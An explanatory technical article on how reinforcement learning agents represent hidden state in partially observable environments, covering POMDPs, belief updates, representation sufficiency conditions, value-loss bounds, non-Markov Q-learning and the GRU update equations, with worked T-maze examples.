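# How reinforcement learning agents represent hidden state: what makes a representation useful, and how GRUs and other memory networks supply it

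## Acting on incomplete observations: the problem and its formal terms

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, picks an action, and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has received so far into an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Most formulations give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

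In the simplest setting, an agent's observation shows everything about the environment that bears on its next decision, but observations are often incomplete. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in a large office building whose sensors sometimes report a corridor as a corner. The robot may be almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Such an agent has to keep information from earlier observations. A common way to do this, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025), is to use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a fixed-size vector and updates it at every step. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is one widely used design. What must that vector contain for the agent to act well, and how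 can an experimenter tell whether it does?

### A maze with one thing to remember

*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) introduced a T-shaped maze that illustrates the problem. The agent starts at the foot of a corridor, where a sign on the first square shows which way to turn at the far end. The remaining corridor squares all look alike, and the junction looks the same whichever turn is correct, so the agent has to remember one bit from the sign. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1, and either turn ends the episode. Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 squares to test memory over long delays without making the task hard in any other way.

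A policy without memory chooses each action from the current observation alone. At the junction it receives the same input in both versions of the maze, so it turns the wrong way half the time. Its expected reward there is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 1.95, compared with 4 for an agent that remembers the sign. With a corridor of length 50 and γ = 0.98, the values at the start are about 0.71 and 1.46, respectively.

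Tossing a coin at the junction doesn't improve the agent's chances, because each side is equally likely and the toss can't recover what the sign showed. Randomness does help some memoryless policies in other tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes an agent looking for a printer, where two places look alike and any deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average. Kaelbling and colleagues also observe that such policies tend to get stuck in loops, which random choice can break.

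The figure of one half assumes that the policy has no clock. With a clock, the agent could bump into the wall once whenever the sign points down, arrive at the junction one step late, and infer the correct turn from the time. The agent would then store the bit in its arrival time instead of in a memory vector. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) makes the more general point that when an agent's memory is imperfect, policies that vary with time can beat policies that do not.

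### The formal model

The standard model of such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) traces it to 1965 work by the control theorist Karl Johan Åström. Operations researchers built methods on the model, and Kaelbling and colleagues brought those methods into artificial intelligence. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) define a POMDP by eight parts and use them to specify the T-maze.

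| Part | Meaning | In the T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the environment | the treasure's side, paired with the agent's position |
| A | the actions | right, up, left, down |
| Ω | the possible observations | sign up, sign down, corridor, junction |
| p₀ | the probabilities of the initial states | first square, each side with probability 0.5 |
| T | the probability of each next state, given state and action | the agent moves one square or stays put against a wall; the side never changes |
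| R | the reward | 4 for the treasure, −0.1 for the wrong turn or for hitting a wall, otherwise 0 |
| O | the probability of each observation, given the state | fixed: each state produces one observation |
| γ | the discount factor | 0.98 |

Under the Markov assumption about T, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must already include anything from the past that still matters. The state s is hidden because the agent receives only an observation o, which the environment generates from s. If the observation always reveals the state, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, and a memoryless policy can be optimal.

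Under partial observability the agent has its history to go on, the sequence of observations and actions so far: h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t). The value of an action therefore depends on the history. The Q-function gives the expected discounted reward of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on:

```
Q(h, a) = max over policies of E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … | h, a ]
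```

After each history, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q. At the T-maze junction, Q(h, up) is 4 for histories h that began with the "up" sign and −0.1 for the others, even though the last observation is the same in both groups.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length (*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, 2016), and a policy defined separately on each one is hard to optimise or even to write down. Practical agents therefore compress the history instead of storing all of it.

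### What the agent carries forward

Call the compressed summary the memory state, m. An encoder φ combines it with the new observation to produce a representation, or vector of features, z:

```
z_t = φ(o_t, m_{t−1})
```

The policy and any value estimates use z_t. The agent computes both z_t and its updated memory, m_t = u(m_{t−1}, o_t), from the same inputs, and in many recurrent agents z_t and m_t are the same vector.

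Some tasks also require the last action as an input, which gives z_t = φ(o_t, a_{t−1}, m_{t−1}). For example, an agent that tracks its position in a dark room has to know which way it just tried to move. The action adds no information if the policy is deterministic and the memory retains enough to reproduce the choice. But during training, agents usually take some actions at random, and they cannot reconstruct those from memory.

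This recursive form is older than deep learning. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, defines an "information state" that the agent computes from the previous information state, the last action and the new observation. Sinha and Mahajan use the same recursion for what they call the agent state, and show that one can unroll it by substituting the formula for m_{t−1}, then the one for m_{t−2}, and so on back to the start. This expresses z_t as a function of the history alone.

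The simplest form of memory is frame stacking, which keeps a window of the last n observations. In the T-maze, this works only if the window reaches back to the first square. A recurrent network has no such fixed limit because its update can in principle hold a value for any number of steps. A GRU does this with learned gates.

### Two meanings of "latent state"

Papers in this field use "latent state" to mean either a learned representation or the environment's own state, which the agent cannot observe. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a name for the representation z, the output of the encoder. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) also uses it for a representation, the output of a GRU that reads a patient's measurements and treatments, and denotes it by s. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks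 Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) uses the term for the environment's state. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) uses both meanings in successive paragraphs, first for the environment's unknown condition and then for a component of a learned model.

"Hidden state" is also ambiguous. The 1996 survey lists it as a name for the problem of incomplete perception, while Lambrechts and colleagues use it for the vector inside the network. It is least confusing to use "hidden state" only for the environment's s and "memory state" only for the network's m.

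The distinction matters because the encoder never receives s, only observations, past actions and its own earlier output. An experimenter running the simulator can look up s at any step and compare it with z, which makes it easy to talk as if the network had access to s too. The history fully determines a deterministic encoder's features, so they can depend on the hidden state only through its effects on the history. Without the sign in the T-maze, no architecture or amount of training would produce features that track the treasure's side.

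Some training methods do use the state s. Lambrechts (2025), in *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future*, studies agents whose value estimator receives extra information about the state during training. The policy still receives only the history.

### When do features carry a hidden variable?

Suppose v is some part of the hidden state, such as the treasure's side. A working criterion is that features carry v if they still vary with v when one holds the current observation fixed. Mutual information makes this exact. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another, and its conditional form measures what z adds to someone who already has o:

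```
I(z; v | o) = Σ p(z, v, o) log₂ [ p(z, v | o) / ( p(z | o) p(v | o) ) ]
```

The sum runs over all values of z, v and o. The features carry v if the result is above zero.

In the T-maze corridor, an encoder without memory always receives the same input, "corridor", and gives the same output. The output therefore doesn't change the odds on the treasure's side, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 and the information is 0 bits. If the memory state retains the sign, the features take one value in "up" mazes and another in "down" mazes. Each matching pair of feature value and treasure side has probability 1/2, where independence would give 1/4, so the sum is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. A memory that holds the wrong side one time in ten carries about 0.53 bits.

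Conditioning on o excludes information that the current observation already provides. On the first square, the sign is in view, so even a memoryless encoder's features differ with the sign and have 1 bit of plain mutual information. The conditional information there is 0, which is the correct value if the aim is to measure what the agent carries forward.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the corridor. Pairs of GRU agents exchanged messages, and each agent had a private variable with three possible values that appeared in its input only at step 0. Linear probes (small models that read a chosen variable from a network's vector) trained on the memory state recovered the agent's own variable with accuracy 1.000 at all ten steps, in all ten training runs. Agents trained without their own messages echoed back to them gave the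 same result, so the echo was not needed to keep the value available.

The evidence for memory is less clear for the other agent's variable. Probe accuracy rose from chance at step 0 to 0.999 by step 2, once messages had arrived, so the GRU's vector did encode the variable by then. This alone does not show memory, because the most recent message may have contained its value.

The criterion tests whether information about the hidden state is present in the features, even if it isn't useful. In a T-maze of length 50, features could also record which of the 49 identical corridor squares the agent is on, up to 5.6 bits of conditional information. This wouldn't help the agent choose an action there, because the best action on every one of those squares is to go right.

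### The belief

If the agent cannot know the hidden state, the most it can extract from the history is a probability for each possibility. This distribution is the belief, b(s) = P(s | h). After a new action a and observation o′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

```
b′(s′) = P(s′ | h, a, o′)
       = P(o′ | s′, h, a) P(s′ | h, a) / P(o′ | h, a)
       = O(o′ | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o′ | h, a)
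```

The last line uses two facts. First, the observation depends only on the state that produced it, so P(o′ | s′, h, a) is O(o′ | s′). Second, the agent chose its action from the history, so the action adds no information about s beyond what the history contains, and the old belief can replace the history in the sum. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The calculation first applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, then weights each state by the probability of the new observation in that state.

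This is almost trivial in the plain T-maze, because the sign moves the belief in the treasure's side from 0.5 to 1, where it stays. It is harder when observations are noisy. Suppose a hidden variable is either 0 or 1, flips with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent gets a reading that is right 80% of the time.

- The agent starts at P(1) = 0.5 and reads "1". The new belief is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.
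- The variable may now flip. The belief falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
- A second reading also gives "1". The belief rises to 0.8 × 0.74 / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26) ≈ 0.92.

Had the second reading been "0", the belief in 1 would have dropped to about 0.42, because the state may have changed since the first reading. The order of readings therefore matters, and a memory that only counted readings of each kind would lose information. An endless run of "1" readings never takes the belief above about 0.96. If the readings stop, the belief drifts back towards 0.5, closing a fifth of the remaining distance at every step. Forgetting at that rate is correct here, but any forgetting is an error in the T-maze, where the side never changes.

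An agent can also learn from what it doesn't observe. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent can recognise only the goal, and its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. It starts out equally likely to be on any of the other three squares. If it tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time, it can assign probability 0.736 to being on the fourth square.

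### Why the belief is enough

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps everything needed for a stated purpose. The belief is a sufficient statistic for acting optimally. *ChronosPerseus* (2022) credits the use of sufficient statistics for this problem to two 1965 works, one by Aoki and the other Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Kaelbling and colleagues give the version that most later work in artificial intelligence relies on.

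The argument runs backwards from the end. With one step left, the value of an action is its expected reward, Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), and the history enters only through b. With more steps left, the value is

```
Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_{o′} P(o′ | b, a) max_{a′} Q(b′, a′)
```

where the Q on the right has one step fewer to go. The belief and the action fix the probability of each next observation, and together with that observation they fix the next belief b′. So if the belief is enough with k steps left, it is enough with k + 1. Discounting extends the result to tasks without an end, because rewards far in the future contribute almost nothing. The agent can treat the belief itself as a fully observed state and discard the history.

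An agent that keeps only the most likely state can't always choose the best action. In the flipping-variable example, the agent might earn a reward for correctly naming the variable's current value, either now or after one more free reading. After the readings "0, 0", the best guess is 0, with probability 0.92, and waiting would lower the chance of being right to 0.84. After "1, 0", the best guess is still 0, but its probability is only 0.58, and waiting would raise the chance of being right to 0.80. The agent should therefore answer now in the first case and wait in the second, even though the most likely value is 0 in both. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about their robot, which should sometimes stop to read a sign on the wall because it is lost.

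### Why agents rarely compute it

The update formula requires T and O, but a reinforcement learning agent usually knows neither, because it has to learn from experience without being told how the environment works. Sinha and Mahajan argue that this rules out using the belief in model-free methods, which learn to act without learning a model of the environment.

The other obstacle is the computation and memory that the belief requires. The update sums over all states at every step, and a state with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n possible values. With 30 variables, the belief is a list of about a billion numbers. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller (1999) note that for large problems a full belief is intractable even to represent, let alone compute. With continuous states the sum becomes an integral, which Lambrechts and colleagues had to approximate with a set of sampled states.

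An agent that has the exact belief must still find a good policy over a continuous space of beliefs. The simplest exact method that Kaelbling and colleagues describe builds conditional plans one step at a time. With 4 actions and 4 observations, there are 4 one-step plans, 1,024 two-step plans and about 4.4 trillion three-step plans, unless the algorithm prunes useless ones along the way. Pruning helps a great deal in practice, but the worst case is still bad, and Murphy calls the whole computation "wildly intractable".

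Recurrent agents learn their memory update through training, so they do not need T or O. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that this update has the same form as the belief update, since both compute a new summary from the old summary, the last action and the new observation. This similarity does not guarantee that the network learns to compute the belief, but it may not have to, because weaker requirements can be enough for acting well. Bakker saw this as an advantage, since an agent trained only on reward may distinguish hidden states only as far as doing so increases reward. In a T-maze of length 50, the belief singles out one of 102 non-terminal states, which amounts to 6.67 bits if the agent visits them equally often, but the agent needs only one of those bits to choose the correct turn.

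## What a representation must preserve: results from theory

The belief is enough for acting optimally, but in the T-maze the agent needs only one bit of it. When unrolled, an encoder φ is a function from the history h to features z = φ(h). Below, these features also serve as the memory state. To establish how much of the history the encoder can discard without reducing the agent's reward, theorists place conditions on φ that determine which histories it may merge, or map to the same features.

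### Three standards

Ni and colleagues arrange the conditions in a hierarchy, extending one that Li and co-workers published in 2006 for fully observed problems. The weakest of their three main standards concerns only values. A representation is value-sufficient if merged histories always have the same optimal action values:

```
φ(h₁) = φ(h₂)   implies   Q(h₁, a) = Q(h₂, a)  for every action a
```

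The other two standards combine four conditions, each of which must hold for every history and action:

```
RP    E[r | h, a]  = R(φ(h), a)           the features predict the expected reward
ZP    P(z′ | h, a) = P_z(z′ | φ(h), a)    the features predict the next features
OP    P(o′ | h, a) = P_o(o′ | φ(h), a)    the features predict the next observation
Rec   φ(h′) = ψ(φ(h), a, o′)              the features update recursively
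```

Here h′ is the history h extended by the action a and the next observation o′, and z′ is φ(h′). A self-predictive representation satisfies RP and ZP, and an observation-predictive representation satisfies RP, OP and Rec. A recurrent network whose features are its memory state satisfies Rec by construction, but a transformer does not, because it attends to the stored history at each step instead of updating a summary.

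None of these conditions involves the hidden state s. Ni and colleagues treat the environment as a black box that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, so the features can omit, without loss, a hidden variable that never affects either. The conditions also set only a minimum for what the features must retain, so an encoder that stored the entire history would satisfy all three standards.

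### Why each standard implies the weaker one

Suppose a representation is observation-predictive. By Rec, the current features, the action and the next observation together fix the next features. By OP, the current features and the action fix the probability of each next observation. Adding up the observations that lead to a given z′ yields

```
P(z′ | h, a) = Σ P_o(o′ | z, a)   over all o′ with ψ(z, a, o′) = z′
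```

The right-hand side depends on the history only through z, which is ZP. The representation is therefore self-predictive.

The backward argument used for the belief also shows that a self-predictive representation is value-sufficient, with z replacing the belief. Under RP, the expected reward depends only on z and the action, and under ZP, so does the distribution of the next features. Histories merged into the same z therefore have equal values and share a best action. The fourth and weakest standard in Ni and colleagues' hierarchy requires only that merged histories share an optimal action.

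### Where the standards come apart

None of the implications holds in reverse. For example, suppose that after one history every action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, while after another every action gives nothing now and 1/γ one step later. A value-sufficient encoder may merge these histories because both have value 1, but a self-predictive encoder must distinguish them because their expected immediate rewards differ.

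The T-maze has a similar gap that matters more for memory. Ten squares before the junction, with γ = 0.98, the optimal values are about 3.27 for going right, 3.14 for going left and 3.10 for bumping into a wall. These values are the same whichever way the sign pointed, because an agent that has seen the sign can expect to reach the treasure. A value-sufficient encoder may therefore merge the "up" and "down" histories all along the corridor, as long as it separates them at the junction. A transformer could do this by attending to the sign observation at the junction, but a recurrent network could not, because merging the histories would already have removed the sign's direction from its state.

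Self-prediction rules out this kind of forgetting. If the features at the junction differ with the sign, then the features one square earlier must predict which of the two will come next, so they must differ too. The same holds for the square before that, and so on back to the start. For a corridor of length 50, the smallest representations that meet each standard have these sizes:

| What merged histories must share | Distinct feature values needed |
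|---|---|
| The optimal action | 3 |
| The optimal value of every action | 52 |
| Expected reward and distribution of the next features | 102 |
| Expected reward and distribution of the next observation, with a recursive update | 102 |

The first row contains "go right", "turn up" and "turn down". The second row has one value for each of the 50 distances from the junction and two at the junction. The last two rows have one value for each non-terminal state.

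To act optimally, a recurrent agent needs to remember only the sign and whether it is at the junction, which makes four combinations. Three of the four standards also require the encoder to record how far away the junction is, although that never changes the best action. Meeting any of these three standards is sufficient for optimal behaviour, but an agent can fail all three and still act optimally.

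In the plain T-maze, the self-predictive and observation-predictive standards coincide. They differ when the agent sees things that don't affect reward. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the state has two components that evolve independently given the action, and only the first affects the reward. The first component alone predicts the reward and its own future, so it is self-predictive, but it can't predict the next observation, which includes the second component.

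Suppose the T-maze had a panel of ten lights, always in view, and each light switched on or off with probability 0.1 at every step. The current pattern would help predict the next one, so an observation-predictive representation would have to distinguish all 1,024 patterns, which raises the count from 102 to 104,448. A self-predictive representation could ignore the panel. If each pattern were instead drawn independently of the past, even an observation-predictive encoder could discard it. In practice such noise can still hurt agents, and Ni and colleagues found that it hurt those trained to predict observations more than those trained to predict their own features.

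Subramanian and colleagues use the term "information state" for features that satisfy RP and ZP, and they list cases where one exists that is much simpler than the belief. In one case, a machine wears out through a series of conditions, and its operator learns the condition only by stopping to inspect it. The condition after the last inspection or repair, together with the time since then, is an information state. It takes countably many values, while the belief is continuous, and the operator can track it without knowing how fast the machine wears out. In systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the mean of the belief is enough. They do not investigate when a small information state exists in general.

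### States made of forecasts

An older line of work, which Littman and co-authors began in 2001, builds the state out of predictions from the start. In a predictive state representation, a "test" is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its forecast is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. The state is a list of forecasts for a few core tests, chosen so that the forecast for any other test follows from them. After the agent takes action a and sees o′, the forecast for a test q becomes

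```
p(q | h, a, o′) = p(a, o′, then q | h) / p(a, o′ | h)
```

Both terms on the right are forecasts the agent can already compute from its old list, so the update doesn't use a hidden state.

For the flipping variable with noisy readings, one core test is enough, namely whether the next reading will be "1". If the agent believes the variable is 1 with probability b, it forecasts a reading of "1" with probability 0.26 + 0.48b. This forecast starts at 0.5, rises to 0.644 after one reading of "1" and to about 0.70 after a second. The agent can recover b exactly from the forecast, so the two hold the same information. But it can check only the forecast against later observations, because it never sees the variable itself. Subramanian and colleagues accordingly note that predictive state representations adapt easily to reinforcement learning.

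They also point out two differences from an information state. Forecasts of observations need not determine rewards, so an agent may have to treat the reward as part of the observation. Predictive state representations also concern the entire future, whereas RP and ZP each concern only the next step. One step is enough for ZP, because features that predict their successors also predict, by repetition, the features any number of steps later. Predicting the next observation is not enough without Rec. In the middle of the T-maze corridor, the next observation is "corridor" whatever the sign showed and whatever the agent does, so an encoder could predict every next observation there without retaining the sign. Ni and colleagues cite a formal counterexample by Castro and co-workers (2009) that shows the same thing. With Rec, the features in the corridor must retain any earlier information required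 to compute later features.

### Why self-prediction needs an anchor

ZP has a trivial solution. An encoder that always outputs the same constant predicts its next features perfectly, but those features are useless. This is possible because the encoder produces both the features used to make the prediction and the features being predicted. OP does not have this weakness because its prediction targets are observations, which the environment supplies.

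RP is one way to exclude the constant. Ni and colleagues prove that correct values work equally well: if an encoder satisfies ZP and some function of its features gives the optimal values, then the features also determine the expected reward. The proof starts from the equation that defines the optimal values and solves it for the reward:

```
E[r | h, a] = Q(h, a) − γ E[ max_{a′} Q(h′, a′) | h, a ]
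```

By assumption, Q(h, a) is a function of z and a, and the values after the next step are a function of z′. By ZP, the distribution of z′ depends only on z and a. The right-hand side is therefore a function of z and a, so RP holds.

The two histories that give a reward of 1 now or 1/γ one step later show why the theorem needs the ZP assumption. Merging them keeps the current values correct. But the first leads to a situation with value 0 and the second to one with value 1/γ. These situations need different features for their values to be correct, and the merged features can't predict which will follow, so ZP fails and the theorem does not apply.

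The result means that an agent that already learns values needs only one extra training objective, predicting its next features, and no separate model of the reward. It assumes exact values, which an agent in training doesn't have, but Ni and colleagues also give an approximate version. If the values are off by at most α and the predicted next features by at most δ, the implied reward is off by at most α + γ(α + ρδ), where ρ measures how strongly the values depend on the features.

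### How much value an approximate representation loses

A trained network will satisfy these conditions only roughly. Subramanian and colleagues define an approximate information state by two error limits that must hold for every history and action. A model predicts rewards and next features from the agent's current features. The predicted reward must be within ε of the true expected reward, and the predicted distribution of the next features must be within δ of the true one. The distance between the distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is twice the usual "total variation" distance. A δ of 0.02 therefore allows the model to misplace at most 1% of the probability.

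Let V be the value function that the agent computes from its model, and α the largest gap between its values and the true optimal ones. Three things can contribute to α: the wrong reward now (ε), the wrong distribution over next features, and the gap that already exists at the next step. The second contributes at most γρδ, where ρ is half the range of V. The third contributes at most γα. Hence α ≤ ε + γρδ + γα, which gives

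```
α ≤ (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)        and        lost value ≤ 2α
```

The factor of 2 arises because the model may undervalue the best policy by α and overvalue the chosen one by α. If rewards span a range of span(r), then V spans at most span(r)/(1 − γ), and the bound becomes

```
lost value ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ) + γ δ span(r) / (1 − γ)²
```

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 0.2 and the second is 1.8, so the agent loses at most 2.0. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so with model errors of about 1%, the agent is guaranteed to lose no more than a fifth of the maximum. With the same errors and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible value is 100. To reduce the prediction term to 1% of the maximum at γ = 0.99, the model could misplace only about one part in 20,000 of the probability.

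The bound can be far above the actual loss, as in the T-maze. Suppose an encoder records the agent's position and drops the sign. Position is enough to predict the next position perfectly, so δ = 0. At the junction, the best prediction from position alone is a reward of 1.95 for either turn, while the actual reward is 4 or −0.1, so ε = 2.05. With γ = 0.98, the bound is 2 × 2.05 / 0.02 = 205, but the actual loss is about 0.75. Sinha and Mahajan give a version of the bound that discounts errors by when they can first occur. Because the agent cannot reach the junction in the first 50 steps, this version lowers the bound to about 75, which is still about 100 times the actual loss. Most of the excess remains because the bound counts the error at every later step, although the agent turns only once.

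Subramanian and colleagues tighten two earlier bounds by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. One of these bounds applies to agents that approximate the belief, and it is weak even after the improvement. If the approximate belief misplaces at most 1% of the probability, γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound allows a loss of 11.2, which is more than the largest possible loss of 10. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee about an agent's behaviour, even when the belief can be read quite accurately from its memory state.

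The proof also indicates which errors matter. Subramanian and colleagues note that the error in the expected next value can replace the term ρδ. A model may therefore predict the next features badly without adding to the loss, if it confuses only outcomes of equal value. The bound is most useful for showing that the loss goes to zero as both errors do, and that prediction errors matter much more as the horizon grows.

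### When the agent's state is not Markov

Many agents use features that do not satisfy ZP even approximately. A window of the last few observations usually fails it, and a GRU may fail it too. When ZP fails, earlier features still help predict the next ones, so the sequence of features is not Markov. The standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning do not cover this case.

Consider Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(z, a) and after each step moves it a little towards r + γ max_{a′} Q(z′, a′). Sinha and Mahajan show that for a fixed encoder with finitely many feature values the estimates still converge, given suitable learning rates and a behaviour policy (the policy that gathers the experience) that keeps trying every action. The limit is the solution of an artificial Markov decision process whose states are the features. Its reward is an average over the hidden states that the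 features fail to tell apart:

```
r_μ(z, a) = Σ_s ζ_μ(s | z) r(s, a)
```

Here ζ_μ(s | z) is the long-run share of time that the environment spends in state s when the features are z and the agent follows the behaviour policy μ. The transition probabilities are averages of the same kind. The values that Q-learning finds here depend on μ, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process they are the same however the agent explores.

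A small example shows how badly this can turn out. Two rooms, A and B, look identical. Going left pays 1 in room A, going right pays 1 in room B, and the other choices pay nothing. After going left the agent is always in B, and after going right it is always in A. It starts in A and has no memory, so its features never change. With γ = 0.9, the possible policies include these:

| Policy | Value from the start |
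|---|---|
| Always right | 0 |
| Always left | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 5 |
| Alternate, beginning with left | 10 |

Suppose the agent explores by going left 80% of the time, and so spends 80% of its time in room B, where going right earns a reward. The average reward is then 0.8 for going right and 0.2 for going left, and Q-learning converges to values of 8 and 7.4. The agent therefore always goes right, which keeps it in room A, where going right earns nothing. The true value of this policy is 0, not the estimated 8. If the agent instead explores by going left only 20% of the time, it learns to always go left, again with an estimated value of 8, and earns 1.

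Sinha and Mahajan observe that the artificial process is an approximate information state, so the bound on lost value applies to any policy Q-learning finds. In this example ε is 0.8 and the bound is 16, which is more than the 10 at stake.

The coin toss does better than either fixed action because it sometimes matches the room by luck. Sinha and Mahajan give an example with three hidden states and no observations, where the best policy without a clock or memory chooses one of the two actions with probability about 0.39. An agent with an information state would not benefit from randomizing in this way.

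Alternation does better still, because the agent can use the time step in place of the memory it lacks. In one of their examples, the agent moves along an endless row of cells. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one gives −1 and sends it back to the first cell. A fixed sequence of actions achieves the maximum discounted return, 1/(1 − γ). The best deterministic policy that uses only the current observation achieves (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³). With γ = 0.9, the two returns are 10 and about 4.0.

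If policies may vary with time, they no longer gain anything from randomness. Sinha and Mahajan prove this by considering a designer who picks the whole sequence of decision rules in advance. The designer tracks the joint distribution of hidden states and features, and the value is a convex function of each decision rule. Such a function is largest at a corner of the set of rules, and the corners are the deterministic rules. This method can in principle compute the best time-varying policy, but it requires a model of the environment and is tractable only for small problems.

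Two more recent results bring the theory closer to the algorithms in use. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) studies Q-learning with a regularizer, an extra term that rewards the policy for some property such as randomness. The paper proves that this form of Q-learning converges to the solution of a regularized version of the same artificial process, which still depends on the behaviour policy. The resulting policy is usually stochastic. With an entropy regularizer, for instance, each action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ), where a smaller β means more randomness.

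In the two-room example, with β = 1 and an exploration policy that goes left 80% of the time, the resulting policy goes right about 65% of the time and has a value of roughly 4.5, compared with 0 for the unregularized policy. With β = 10 it almost always goes right, and its value falls to about 0.05. Regularization helps here only because it happens to add about the right amount of noise, since the algorithm cannot detect that alternation would be better.

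Sinha and colleagues extend the proof to agents whose policies repeat with a fixed period and that keep a separate table of values for each phase. With a period of 2, such an agent can learn to alternate between the rooms, but only if its exploration already differs between odd and even steps. If it explores by flipping a fair coin at every step, both rooms are equally likely in both phases and all the values are equal.

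These results apply to tables with one entry for each combination of features and action, but a neural network's features are vectors of continuous numbers. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, considers the simplest step from tables toward neural networks, in which the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. Estimating the value of a given policy still converges if the process settles into stable long-run averages and its dependence on the past fades fast enough. Q-learning may not converge, though it does in special cases, such as when the features divide the possible inputs into bins, which makes the problem tabular again.

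For agents whose memory is a window of recent observations, Kara splits the error in a policy's estimated value into a part due to the limits of the weighted sum and a part due to what lies outside the window. The second part is small if old information becomes irrelevant, as it does for the flipping variable but not for the sign in the T-maze.

### Whether training finds such a representation

All the convergence results above assume a fixed encoder, but a recurrent agent learns its encoder and value estimates at the same time. Its experience also changes as it learns, because the policy that collects that experience depends on both.

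Encoders are usually trained for ZP by minimizing the squared difference between the predicted features and the actual next features z′. Ni and colleagues show that when the next observation is uncertain, this loss has two parts: the error in predicting the average z′, and the variance of z′ around that average. Training can reduce the second part by making the encoder's features vary less, which removes the information that the agent could not have predicted, such as a sign that comes into view unexpectedly.

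The common remedy is to stop the gradient through z′, so that training treats z′ as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction. Training then leaves an encoder unchanged if it already predicts its average next features correctly, which may not happen without the stopped gradient. Matching the average is still a weaker condition than ZP. If one history always leads to the feature value 0 and another leads to −1 or 1 with equal probability, both have an average of 0 even though their next features are distributed differently.

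Ni and colleagues also prove that stopping the gradient prevents the features from collapsing to a constant. The proof assumes a linear encoder that reads a fixed window of the history, a linear predictor that is always optimal for the current encoder, and no reward signal. The matrix φᵀφ, which determines the lengths of the encoder's feature directions and the angles between them, then keeps its initial value throughout training, so features that start out distinct stay distinct. They may still contain nothing useful, since a random encoder has distinct features too.

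Ni and colleagues do not analyze convergence for an encoder that learns from reward and self-prediction together, and they caution that their results may not hold beyond linear models. Subramanian and colleagues propose training on a weighted sum of ε² and δ², which in practice is averaged over the histories the agent has met. But the bound on lost value requires limits that hold for every history, including those the agent has never seen.

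## How a GRU stores and updates information

A GRU is a particular formula for the memory update, with weights that training adjusts. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it for translating text, as a simpler relative of the long short-term memory network (LSTM). In the form that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) use in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, with offsets added, one step is:

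```
u_t = σ(W_u x_t + V_u m_{t−1} + d_u)                update gate
r_t = σ(W_r x_t + V_r m_{t−1} + d_r)                reset gate
c_t = tanh(W_c x_t + V_c (r_t ⊙ m_{t−1}) + d_c)     candidate
m_t = (1 − u_t) ⊙ m_{t−1} + u_t ⊙ c_t               new memory state
```

In an agent, the input x_t is the last action together with the new observation. The matrices W weight the input, the matrices V weight the old memory, and the vectors d are constant offsets. The function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^{−y}) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. A GRU with 32 components, or units, and 8 inputs has 3 × (32 × 8 + 32 × 32 + 32) = 3,936 adjustable numbers.

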